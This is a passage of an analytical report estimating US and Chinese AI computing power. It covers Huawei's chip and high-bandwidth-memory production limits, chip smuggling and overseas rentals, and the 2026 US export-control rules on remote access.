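Counting by arithmetic speed undervalues Nvidia's H20, which has weak arithmetic but very fast memory. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. Yet it considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 at inference, or serving models to users. If each H20 counted as one full H100, the legal Chinese stock in the worked example would rise from 1.1 million to about 2.4 million, and the starting ratio would drop from 13:1 to about 6:1. This overstates the effect, because many newer American chips also have faster memory than the H100 and would gain on such a measure too. Still, H100-equivalents understate how well equipped a country with many H20s is for inference.

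Other adjustments lower the estimate of China's computing power. No one has independently shown that Huawei's chips reach their rated speed in large clusters. Nvidia will not repair smuggled chips, so running a large cluster of them is risky, although other engineers may learn to repair them.

ChinaTalk also doubts that Chinese developers can use rented chips for large-scale training, arguing that signals take too long to travel between China and a foreign data centre. This seems unconvincing, because the chips in a training run mainly exchange data with one another inside the data centre, and the engineers can be almost anywhere. A reader of the article raised a similar objection and suggested that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are the bigger obstacle.

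### Chips sold and chips running

More chips have been sold than are running. Epoch AI mostly counts a chip when its maker records the revenue, which may happen when the chip reaches a company that assembles servers. The server must then be shipped to a data centre and installed. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if this delay averaged one quarter, and about 12 million if it averaged two.

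The delay affects both countries, but it probably reduces the American total by a larger share, because American companies have been adding chips faster and so have more of their stock still on its way at any moment. The US-to-China ratio of working chips is therefore likely to be somewhat lower than the ratio of chips sold. None of these estimates subtracts chips that have burned out. Doing so would probably raise the ratio, because China's legally imported chips are older on average.

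### Electricity

China has far more electricity to spare. American data centres used an estimated 184 to 231 terawatt-hours in 2024 and Chinese ones 140, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. China as a whole used about twice as much electricity as the United States, so data centres' share of national consumption was roughly three times as large in the United States.

American demand is also growing fast enough to strain any grid. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 3.3 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. According to forecasts cited by Epoch AI, each will have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. That combined increase of about 7 to 9 gigawatts in one year would equal the power used by 5 to 7 million American homes. Running around the clock, the added capacity, some of which may be abroad, would use about a third as much electricity as all American data centres did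 in 2024. Money is less of an obstacle than permits and grid connections. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that America's biggest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026.

China needs some of its surplus power to make up for less efficient chips. If the three running buildings at Horinger account for three-quarters of the 286 megawatts, they use about 2.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts for 1.74 million H100-equivalents works out at 1.1 kilowatts each. The comparison is crude because the two capacity figures may not cover the same equipment, but the gap of more than two to one is consistent with Huawei's lag in efficiency.

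China has enough electricity to cover the waste. Even at Horinger's rate, the 1.8 million H100-equivalents in the country would draw less than 5 gigawatts before cooling, or about 42 terawatt-hours over a year. That is less than a third of what Chinese data centres used in 2024.

If the United States ran short of power, the first sign would be chips waiting to be switched on. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, so a country whose stock grew at that rate, and whose new chips all waited a year for electricity, would be running only about a third of what it owned. The United States would have had 4.7 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 instead of 14.2 million, compared with 1.8 million in China. Delays on that scale have not happened, and CoreWeave, an American cloud company, cut its installation time during 2025 from about three months to a matter of weeks.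 But if grid connections become the bottleneck, the American lead in working chips could shrink even as its lead in chip sales grew.

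## Estimating how many AI chips China can make

In 2026, the supply of high-bandwidth memory limits how much compute China can add without American chips. Chinese foundries could probably make processors for several million AI chips a year, but the country's memory makers can supply enough high-bandwidth memory for only about 250,000.

### From wafers to chips

Factories print many copies of a die on a silicon wafer 300 millimetres across, and the yield is the share of those copies that work. An AI chip needs both processor dies and memory dies, so whichever runs out first limits production:

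chips = A × the smaller of (Wₚ × Dₚ × Yₚ ÷ Nₚ) and (Wₘ × Dₘ × Yₘ ÷ Nₘ)

W is the number of wafers available in a year, D the number of dies on each wafer, Y the yield, N the number of dies in one chip, and A the share of chips that survive final assembly. The subscripts p and m stand for processors and memory. Multiplying the result by the performance of one chip gives total compute.

The Ascend 950DT, Huawei's best chip of 2026, has two processor dies of about 400 square millimetres each and, in the smaller version, four stacks of eight memory dies. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimate that Huawei needs no more than 20,000 SMIC wafers a month. About 143 of the 950DT's processor dies fit on a wafer. In Epoch AI's illustration of yield, if 70 percent of 137-square-millimetre phone processors work, only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies would,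 because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. The same defect density implies a yield of about 35 percent at 400 square millimetres.

The memory inputs come mostly from *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* by Wang, Xie and Patel (2026). They expect CXMT to increase its wafers for high-bandwidth memory from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026. They estimate that 35 percent of the dies work and that 70 percent of those survive stacking, for an overall yield of about 25 percent. Epoch AI allows for the gradual ramp-up and a five-month wait between wafer and finished chip, which cuts the year's usable wafers from 360,000 to about 90,000. It assumes Huawei gets three-quarters of CXMT's output and everything from XMC, a maker a tenth of CXMT's size. The number of memory dies per wafer below is an assumption based on a die of about 120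 square millimetres.

| Input | Processors | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers for Huawei in a year | 240,000 | 76,500 |
| Dies per wafer | 143 | 520 |
| Yield | 35% | 24.5% |
| Dies per chip | 2 | 32 |
| Chips before assembly | 6.0 million | 0.30 million |
| Chips if 80 percent survive assembly | 4.8 million | 0.24 million |

The estimate is therefore about 240,000 chips, or 120,000 H100-equivalents. As expected, this matches Epoch AI's median for chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory, because most of the inputs are the same.

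The processor inputs are less certain, but that hardly affects the result. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have capacity for 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) relays a Nikkei report that put the whole country's advanced output below 20,000 wafers a month. Even if Huawei got only 5,000 wafers a month, it could make processors for 1.2 million chips, five times as many as the memory allows.

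### What Huawei will make in 2026

Huawei will make far more than 240,000 chips this year because it has found other sources of memory. Epoch AI's September 2026 study of Huawei's roadmap estimates each supply separately and arrives at 1.5 million chips, the number the Wall Street Journal reported Huawei expects to ship.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100-equivalents (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
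| Ascend 950PR | Ordinary, slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Huawei designed the 950PR to work around the shortage of high-bandwidth memory. A model first reads the whole prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and then writes the answer piece by piece, which depends more on fast memory. Huawei sells the 950PR for the reading stage, where slow memory does less harm, and saves its high-bandwidth memory for the 950DT.

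The stockpile came from a gap in the export controls. The US announced a ban on selling this memory to China on 2 December 2024 but gave companies until 31 December to comply. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung shipped 7 million stacks that month, out of about 13 million that China accumulated. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the stockpile in 2026. The smuggling figures are much less certain. Epoch AI inferred them from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory and calls them highly speculative.

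Huawei's chips for 2026 total about 880,000 H100-equivalents, against 23 million for Nvidia. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) summarises this as roughly 25 times less compute. Nvidia makes about four times as many chips, and each is around seven times as fast.

Comparisons by Chinese users suggest that these ratings are about right. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told investors to count about four Ascend chips as equal to one Nvidia Blackwell. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* puts the ratio for the 950 series at 4.5 to 5.1, depending on the models compared. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reports that DeepSeek's researchers found the older 910C performs 60 percent as well as an H100. The 910C's rated speed would suggest 76 percent.

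### Why the published shares differ

Published estimates of China's output in 2026 range from half a percent to 4 percent of America's, partly because they compare different things.

| Estimate | Chinese output | American output | Share in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure cited by Anthropic | Huawei | Nvidia | 4% |
| Epoch AI, all memory | Huawei | Nvidia | 3.8% |
| Feith | Huawei | All US production | 0.9–2.3% |
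| Epoch AI, Chinese high-bandwidth memory only | Huawei | Nvidia | About 0.5% |

The third row comes from *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026), Senate committee testimony by a former Trump administration official who favours tighter controls. Feith cites the Institute for Progress, a think tank, which expects Huawei to make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips and the United States 6.89 million. The American figure covers the whole country, so it should include the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. A year of Google's chips, at the rate Broadcom shipped them in the third quarter, would add 8 million H100-equivalents to Nvidia's 23 million and reduce Huawei's 3.8 percent to 2.8 percent.

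But the denominator explains less of the gap than it seems to. Somala and Bye's comparisons imply that a B300 equals about 3.5 H100s. At that rate, Feith's American total is 24 million H100-equivalents, hardly more than Epoch AI's figure for Nvidia alone, but Feith's Huawei total is only 0.2 to 0.6 million, well below Epoch AI's 0.88 million. Most of the disagreement is therefore about Huawei. Feith's Huawei range falls between Epoch AI's two estimates, roughly what one would forecast by assuming that Huawei had less foreign or substitute memory.

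Anthropic's second figure, 2 percent in 2027, looks plausible for the same reason. By then Huawei will have used up its stockpile, and Nvidia will have moved to faster chips.

It is also easy to confuse chips with dies. *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips* (RCR Wireless, 2025) relays a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million dies in 2026. That number is almost identical to Epoch AI's estimate of chips, but at two dies per chip it amounts to at most 800,000 chips, about half the estimate. Epoch AI credits Huawei with about 80 percent of the AI compute that Chinese designers produce, so the national total for 2026 would be about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or nearly 5 percent of Nvidia's.

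### The forecast to 2031

The lack of EUV machines mainly limits what each chip can do. SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors per square millimetre, Epoch AI reports, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chip fits 224 million. SMIC's next process should increase that density by only 20 percent. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep its twofold density advantage through 2030, because it will also keep moving to finer processes.

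The main bottleneck will therefore change. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Nvidia would have 73 times as much usable memory in 2026 and would pair each gigabyte with 2.7 times as much compute, for a total compute gap of nearly 200 to 1. By 2028 CXMT's expansion should cut the memory gap to 11 to 1, but Nvidia's compute per gigabyte will have grown to 9 times Huawei's, which still leaves a compute gap of about 100 to 1. Huawei does better on memory bandwidth, which matters more for serving models, with about 3 percent of Nvidia's output in 2028.

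Epoch AI gives only a rough scenario for 2030. If Chinese factories start 2 million memory wafers a month, more than most analysts expect, and devote 30 percent to high-bandwidth memory, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year. That is far fewer than the nearly 100 million Nvidia should make in 2028, but it would be 14 to 20 times Huawei's output in 2026 and not far short of the 20 million that all companies had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. China could stay far behind and still have enough chips for many uses that are possible only for American companies today.

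Huawei hopes to make up for its larger transistors with LogicFolding, which stacks one processor die on top of another. By 2031 it aims to match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process while still using much larger transistors. The first test is a phone chip in 2026, and the first Ascend chip to use the technique is due in 2030. Large dies are much harder to stack. At the defect rate in the earlier illustration, about half of all two-die stacks would work at phone size but only about 1 percent at 800 square millimetres, unless the factory could discard bad dies before stacking. Nvidia plans to stack denser dies in 2028.

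Huawei has since brought its plans forward. The Ascend 960DT should be ready in the first quarter of 2027, nine months early, according to *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Somala and Bye took the new schedule into account. Huawei now plans a sevenfold gain over two generations, compared with the fourfold gain assumed in Epoch AI's full study, but part of this comes from switching to less precise number formats. They still expect Huawei to remain about four years behind through 2030.

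Huawei is trying to compensate for its weaker chips by linking more of them together. Its executive Eric Xu has conceded that a single Ascend cannot match Nvidia's chips, IEEE ComSoc reports, but says that Huawei's SuperPoDs are the most powerful systems in the world. The new SuperPoD links 8,192 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. This could make weak chips considerably more useful, but it doesn't increase their supply. The 950DTs that Huawei can make this year with Chinese memory would fill only 29 SuperPoDs.

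### Where Chinese factories stand now

Huali, part of the Hua Hong group, is preparing China's second 7-nanometre production line, after SMIC's, according to a Reuters report cited by TrendForce. The unnamed sources in the Nikkei report described targets of 100,000 advanced wafers (presumably a month) within one or two years, and another 500,000 by 2030. Meeting these targets would add little to AI chip output without enough memory to match. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) cites SMIC's monthly capacity of about 1.12 million eight-inch-equivalent wafers as a sign of progress, but that figure is no guide to AI chip output because it covers all of SMIC's products, most of them far simpler than an AI processor.

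CXMT is improving quickly at ordinary memory. In September it began mass production of a new generation using quadruple patterning, which turns each printed line into four finer ones (Zhang and Tao, 2026, *Chinese chipmaker CXMT's 5th-generation memory-chip platform enters mass production*). High-bandwidth memory is harder to make because the dies are larger and can crack or warp when stacked. CXMT has started making HBM3E, a type close to the current frontier, but only in small quantities, according to The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was making high-bandwidth memory in volume as of 25 November, although Huawei was shipping its own brand of it without naming the manufacturer.

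Part of the problem is that CXMT earns more from ordinary memory than from high-bandwidth memory during the present memory shortage. It also gets more than three times as many bits from each wafer of ordinary memory. Wang and colleagues note that less than a tenth of CXMT's capacity will go to high-bandwidth memory at the end of 2026, and that its share prospectus lists no high-bandwidth memory project. They expect government pressure to change this.

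China's own lithography machines are further off. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had built an EUV prototype, using some parts from old ASML machines. StratNews Global's *China's Manhattan Project Targets Semiconductors* says the government wants it to produce working chips by 2028, but TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* says people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. The prototype had made no chips by August 2026 (James, 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*). In October a start-up, Langdao Silex, unveiled a 15-watt EUV light source, which is far too weak for a factory, and promised a commercial version in three to five years. Specialists interviewed by Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, doubted that China could build a viable machine within a decade. One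 of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, said China had announced a simpler lithography machine some years ago, but he had yet to hear of a factory using it in mass production.

Low, Turner and Dean (2026) give the most careful public forecast in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. Their baseline is ASML, which took 13 years to get from shipping its first EUV tools in 2006 to commercial chips in 2019. They expect Chinese EUV machines to be in large-scale use in the late 2030s, and the better kind of DUV machine, which focuses light through a layer of water, in the mid-2030s. One company's history is limited evidence for a forecast. China can hire people who know how ASML did it and buy some of the parts, which should save time, but it also has to replace 5,100 suppliers. An earlier prediction was badly wrong. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* relayed reports that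 Huawei was aiming for volume production with EUV by 2027.

### What could make output jump

More foreign memory would raise China's chip output fastest. Patel and colleagues estimated in 2025 that with enough foreign memory Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026, instead of about 300,000 with Chinese memory alone. That would be nearly 4 million H100-equivalents, or about a sixth of Nvidia's output. It would take about 40 million memory stacks, and the three big suppliers already can't meet demand.

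Smuggling on that scale is hard to imagine. Epoch AI calculates that ten times Huawei's domestic supply in 2028 would cost over $40 billion and bring Huawei to only 11 percent of Nvidia's production. CXMT could instead devote more wafers to Huawei's memory and raise its yield. Doubling both in the worked example would give Huawei nearly a million 950DTs, equivalent to about 2 percent of Nvidia's output this year. New software that needed less memory bandwidth would also help, though it would help Nvidia's customers too.

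Once memory stopped being the constraint, output would depend on foreign chipmaking machines. Low and colleagues report that China imported about 180 DUV lithography machines between 2021 and 2024 and can still buy one immersion model, the NXT:1980Di, which Patel and colleagues consider capable of making 7-nanometre chips. Patel and colleagues add that when the United States restricts a machine, Japan and the Netherlands often follow six months later or not at all, which gives Chinese buyers time to stock up. Under the MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, the United States would press both countries to align their rules with its own and would apply US law to their machines if they refused. Chinese toolmakers could not quickly make up for lost imports, since they make about five DUV machines a year compared with ASML's 130, according to James.

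### Do the controls speed up self-reliance?

Critics say the controls have pushed China to build an industry it would otherwise have left to foreigners. IO+'s *China's all-or-nothing race for chip independence* (2025) calls the blockade a catalyst for the EUV prototype. Feith replies that Beijing wanted self-reliance long before the controls, and that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable restrictions. Those examples show that China can build an industry without controls, but the controls could still have strengthened its push into chips.

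Beijing was spending heavily before October 2022. It set up a national chip fund with about 139 billion yuan in 2014 and a second with about 204 billion in 2019. Hefei put up 80 percent of the first 18 billion yuan for CXMT in 2016, Wang and colleagues report, and local state investors stayed through nearly a decade of losses. The EUV programme began around 2019, before the broad controls but after Washington had started pressing the Dutch to withhold EUV machines, so either side of the argument can cite it as evidence.

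Spending rose afterwards. The third national fund, in 2024, was worth 344 billion yuan, although the second had also been much larger than the first. Huawei's spending on chipmaking machines rose more sharply, from almost nothing in 2022 to $7.3 billion in 2024, which made it the fourth-largest buyer in the world, according to Patel and colleagues. Huawei had relied on TSMC until the United States cut it off in 2020, so it is hard to believe that it would have built its own factories on this scale without the controls.

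Chinese statements can support either view. According to Feith, leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have said publicly that a shortage of advanced chips holds them back. Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms analyst, told Tao that a long halt in Nvidia's H200 sales could speed up the switch to domestic chips. Both can be true, because a shortage hurts immediately while new factories take years to build. Patel and colleagues report that Beijing asked Washington in trade talks to relax the controls on high-bandwidth memory, which suggests that Beijing did not think those controls were helping China.

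The objection is strongest for finished chips. Each H200 that Alibaba buys takes an order away from Huawei, which improves its software partly by learning from customers. But Beijing may not let such sales displace many Huawei chips. Washington approved the H200 in December 2025, but China had received none by April, and Feith suggests that some officials wanted Chinese developers to rely on Huawei. Selling China more chipmaking machines and memory, by contrast, would directly raise Huawei's output.

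Nobody can observe how China would have developed without export controls, but TSMC might still be making Huawei's chips, SMIC might have EUV machines, and Chinese developers would probably have far more compute, most of it foreign. The controls have very likely made Chinese companies try harder, but there is little evidence that China will be able to make advanced chips in volume any sooner as a result. Any such speed-up will come too late to matter if the contest is decided by 2028, but the factories Huawei is building now could matter a great deal if it lasts until the late 2030s, when Low and colleagues expect Chinese EUV machines to reach large-scale use.

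## Tracing the American chips that Chinese developers use

Chinese factories will take years to catch up, so Chinese developers still rely heavily on American chips. They buy some legally, get some from smugglers, and rent some in data centres outside China. Renting probably gives them more computing power than smuggling or the recent licensed sales, and until November 2026 US law hardly restricted it. The amounts matter to the claim that a window is closing, because Anthropic and others blame leaks for keeping the American lead in models small.

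### Licensed sales

The H20 and the H200 matter most here. Under the August 2025 deal, Nvidia could sell the H20 if it gave Washington 15 percent of the proceeds. Chinese customers have bought about 1.5 million H20s, which amount to only 224,000 H100-equivalents. The H200 has the same rated speed as the H100, almost seven times that of the H20, and more memory than the H100.

In *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the terms for selling H200s and weaker chips to China. BIS rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 or H200 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 16,000. The new limit of 21,000 allows sales of the H200 but not of Nvidia's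 newer Blackwell chips.

The other terms protect American customers and restrict who may use the chips. Nvidia must certify that sales to China will not delay any American order, and China may receive no more than half as many H200s as customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the licence application must list any remote users with headquarters in China. These terms apply only to chips shipped from the United States to users in China or Macau. Licence applications to supply a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia still face a presumption of denial.

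Beijing moved more slowly than Nvidia. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, which wants tighter controls, Beijing approved purchases by Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and press reports suggested that more than 400,000 H200s could reach leading Chinese firms. But in April 2026 the researcher Andrew Lohn testified that Chinese firms had not yet bought any. Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of China's semiconductor industry association, described imports as a stopgap: "The purpose of importing is to catch up better."

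Lohn's statement is now out of date. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H20 and H200, in the quarter that ended on 25 October. If these were all H200s at an assumed $30,000 each, China got about 80,000 of them, a fifth of the number in the press reports. The sales were small compared with Nvidia's data-centre revenue that quarter, which was $107.6 billion according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

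On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts that the company had stopped shipping Hopper chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. Its new chair, Harvey Jones, said that national security was changing Nvidia's market. Nvidia can also sell China two weaker chips, the L20 and L2, but the House committee describes those sales as limited.

### Diversion through third countries

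A smuggled chip usually passes through a company outside China that claims to be the final user. This is illegal because the US licence requirement applies to every later sale of the chip. BIS also requires a licence for sales to a Chinese company's subsidiaries in other countries. It confirmed this only on 31 May 2026, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), and Trump administration officials disputed whether the rules had ever left a gap. If there was a gap, some Chinese subsidiaries may have openly bought chips that appear in neither the smuggling nor the rental estimates.

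Court cases provide the firmest evidence, and they vary widely in size. The House committee reports that in August 2025 US prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals with exporting tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips through a company called ALX Solutions, in at least 21 shipments through Singapore and Malaysia. The charges against executives of the server maker Supermicro concern $2.5 billion of servers, and ChinaTalk raised its median estimate for 2025 by 30 percent after news of that case alone. A total that depends so heavily on a few big cases could be far too low if investigators have missed one.

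Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, is harder to classify. American officials were investigating whether it supplied US compute to Chinese customers. Rhodium Group cites reports that the Commerce Department paused the inquiry after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and that the department delayed sanctions for months although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted it to act. On 23 November 2026 Commerce put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian organisations on its Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to sell them American technology. The listing does not show where Megaspeed's chips went. If they ended up in China, they were smuggled, but if Chinese customers used them remotely, BIS had long treated that business as outside its rules.

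Nvidia denies breaking the law. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive in November after leaks about his ties to a Megaspeed executive, but the board brought him back on 23 November (Occhino, 2026, *Jensen Huang faces Congress after Trump 'made the deal' to restore him*). On 1 December he told a closed congressional hearing of his "firm belief" that Nvidia had not violated US laws (Combs, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang delivers opening statement at first US congressional hearing*). He also denied sharing confidential information with the executive (CBS News, *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing*). Two days later, senators from both parties questioned him in public about smuggling and the sales to Megaspeed (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang's denial concerns Nvidia's own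 conduct, and Nvidia could have obeyed every rule while its customers, or their customers, sent large numbers of chips to China.

### Testing the estimate of 1.5 gigawatts

The highest estimate of smuggling comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the chip industry. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. The paper relies partly on private sources and keeps many details for paying subscribers, but it also presents some evidence from public trade statistics.

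Nanos and colleagues use a difference in how customs offices record goods. Suppose a Taiwanese factory sends a server to a company in Malaysia, which sends it on to Shanghai. Taiwan records an export to Malaysia because it lists exports by destination. China records an import from Taiwan because it lists imports by the country where they were made. The server therefore appears in China's imports from Taiwan but not in Taiwan's exports to China. They find that the value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan reports exporting to China.

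That ratio alone is poor evidence of smuggling. A legal server that stops in Malaysia widens the gap as much as an illegal one, and the same customs code covers general-purpose servers, which China can buy freely. Nanos and colleagues acknowledge both problems, so they also look at prices. Dividing the value of the Indonesian and Malaysian trade by the number of units gives an average of $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, which they say only AI servers cost.

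An example shows why the price is better evidence. If an AI server costs $500,000 and an ordinary one $10,000, an average price of $400,000 means that AI servers make up about 80 percent of the units and over 99 percent of the value. This estimate depends on an accurate count of units. If a customs office records a rack of forty ordinary servers as one unit, the price per unit is also $400,000, even though the rack contains no AI servers.

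Price also doesn't show whether an AI server had a licence. Servers that came through Malaysia or Indonesia very probably did not have one, because the January rule relaxed licensing only for exports from the United States. But Nanos and colleagues also count servers that China imported directly, and some of those could contain chips that Nvidia sold under licence.

One estimate puts the trade visible in public statistics at about $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 per eight-chip server, that would buy 220,000 chips. They would equal about 0.2 million H100s if they were all H200s, or 0.5 million if they were all Blackwell B200s, which are about 2.3 times as fast.

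Converting the 1.5 gigawatts is less straightforward, because it is unclear whether the figure covers only the chips or everything in the data centre. Epoch AI has estimated that about 15 million H100-equivalents worldwide draw about 10 gigawatts, or 0.67 kilowatts each. At that rate,

1.5 million kilowatts ÷ 0.67 kilowatts ≈ 2.25 million H100-equivalents.

OpenAI's data centres, however, need about 1.1 kilowatts of capacity per H100-equivalent. At that rate the answer is 1.4 million.

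| Estimate of smuggled chips | Period | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 0.45 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 0.66 million |
| Nanos and colleagues, trade statistics only | 2026 | 0.2–0.5 million |
| Nanos and colleagues, all sources | To late 2026 | 1.4–2.25 million |

The lower conversion is close to what the other evidence supports, since Epoch AI's median plus the top of the range from trade statistics comes to about 1.2 million chips. The higher conversion would require about a million more. Nanos and colleagues believe that re-exports from the United States are the largest single source, which could help fill the gap, but they give the details only to subscribers.

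Even if all 2.25 million chips had been in China at the end of 2025, the United States would still have been well ahead, by about 3 to 1 instead of the 5 to 1 in the earlier worked example.

### Renting chips abroad

For most of the period since 2022, Chinese companies could not import advanced Nvidia chips but could rent thousands of them. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not subject to its export rules. This advice still applied when Chinese developers began looking for compute abroad.

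The largest Chinese companies took advantage of it. The House committee cites reports that Alibaba was training its latest Qwen models in Southeast Asian data centres, and that ByteDance was using Aolani Cloud to deploy about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia. That single rental deal could give ByteDance the equivalent of about 82,000 H100s, nearly the same as Cottier and Bye's central estimate for Huawei's data centre at Horinger, one of the largest AI data centres in China. If the report about Alibaba is right, Chinese firms can use rented chips for large-scale training, which ChinaTalk doubted.

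The total is much less certain than these examples. ChinaTalk's simulation put it at about 1.0 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and King's range was 670,000 to 9 million. An October 2026 estimate also starts at 1 million and projects 2.8 million by the end of 2027. If both figures of 1 million were right, Chinese firms would have rented no more in October than ten months earlier, even though chip sales were growing very quickly. It seems more likely that the later figure is out of date or that one of the two is wrong. The projection also predates the November 2026 rule, so at best it indicates what would have happened without that rule.

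### What the November 2026 rule changes

News reports and law firms date the rule differently because it came out in stages. BIS dated its announcement 15 November and filed the text for public inspection on 16 November. The Federal Register published it on 19 November, and it took effect that day, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains. It is an interim final rule, so it already applies while BIS collects comments until 19 January 2027. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

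The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) regulates the delivery of chips, without declaring that renting them out is an export. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre if it knows that the data centre will provide a "significant volume" of compute to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The requirement also applies if the data centre takes on such a customer after receiving the chips.

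Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at a TPP of 12 million, counted across all the data centres an operator has linked together, which is equivalent to about 750 H100s. At 30 percent of their rated speed, 750 H100s would take about 14 years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, so a Chinese developer below the threshold could not train a frontier model, though it could run a modest service. ByteDance's reported 36,000 chips in Malaysia have a combined TPP about 100 times the threshold.

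Data centres that already serve Chinese customers on this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS will decide each case individually, so the rule could end most of these rentals or leave many in place. The rule also exempts the recommender systems that social media companies and online shops use to choose what to show people. The exemption matters a great deal to ByteDance, whose TikTok depends on such a system. It also makes BIS's job difficult, because chips that recommend videos can also train language models.

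A separate part of the rule targets smuggling. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Sales to companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports them. This gives American cloud companies in Malaysia an advantage over local competitors, although they still need a licence if they serve large Chinese customers. BIS also threatens import restrictions and tighter controls on countries that tolerate evasion.

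The rule also tightens the checks that foundries must make on their customers. According to the House committee, TSMC made nearly three million dies for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which diverted them to Huawei. Chip designers in restricted countries now have fewer ways to show that an advanced chip is not meant for an AI data centre. Finally, BIS formally repeals the Diffusion Rule.

Some companies pulled back within weeks. Nanos and colleagues cite a report in the Korean business publication Chosun Biz that Nvidia asked its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro have reportedly warned buyers in the region that they cannot fill existing orders, and some data centres with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. Banks have also paused related loans. These reactions could reduce Chinese access before BIS decides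 any licence applications, but they may be temporary if it grants many.

Companies may also challenge the rule. Morrison Foerster says BIS makes "contestable" claims about the legal status of earlier data centres that gave Chinese companies remote access. Operators who relied on the 2009 and 2014 advice have reason to object.

The rule's restrictions on remote access apply to chips bound for overseas data centres, but Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company can still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

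## Judging whether data favours either side

In 2018 many people expected data to decide the AI contest in China's favour. Kai-Fu Lee, a former president of Google China, made the argument famous in his book *AI Superpowers*. In an interview for WBUR's *What Does The Future Of Tech Hold?* (2018), Lee said that the era of research was over and that success now meant applying known methods to banking, driving and computer vision. Algorithms perform better with more examples to learn from, and China's huge online population produces a lot of them, so, he said, "China is going to be the new Saudi Arabia". NYU Tandon's *Why China could win the ‘AI superpowers’ war against the US* relays Lee's forecast that China could pull ahead in as few as two years. Lee ran a venture capital firm that invested in Chinese AI companies.

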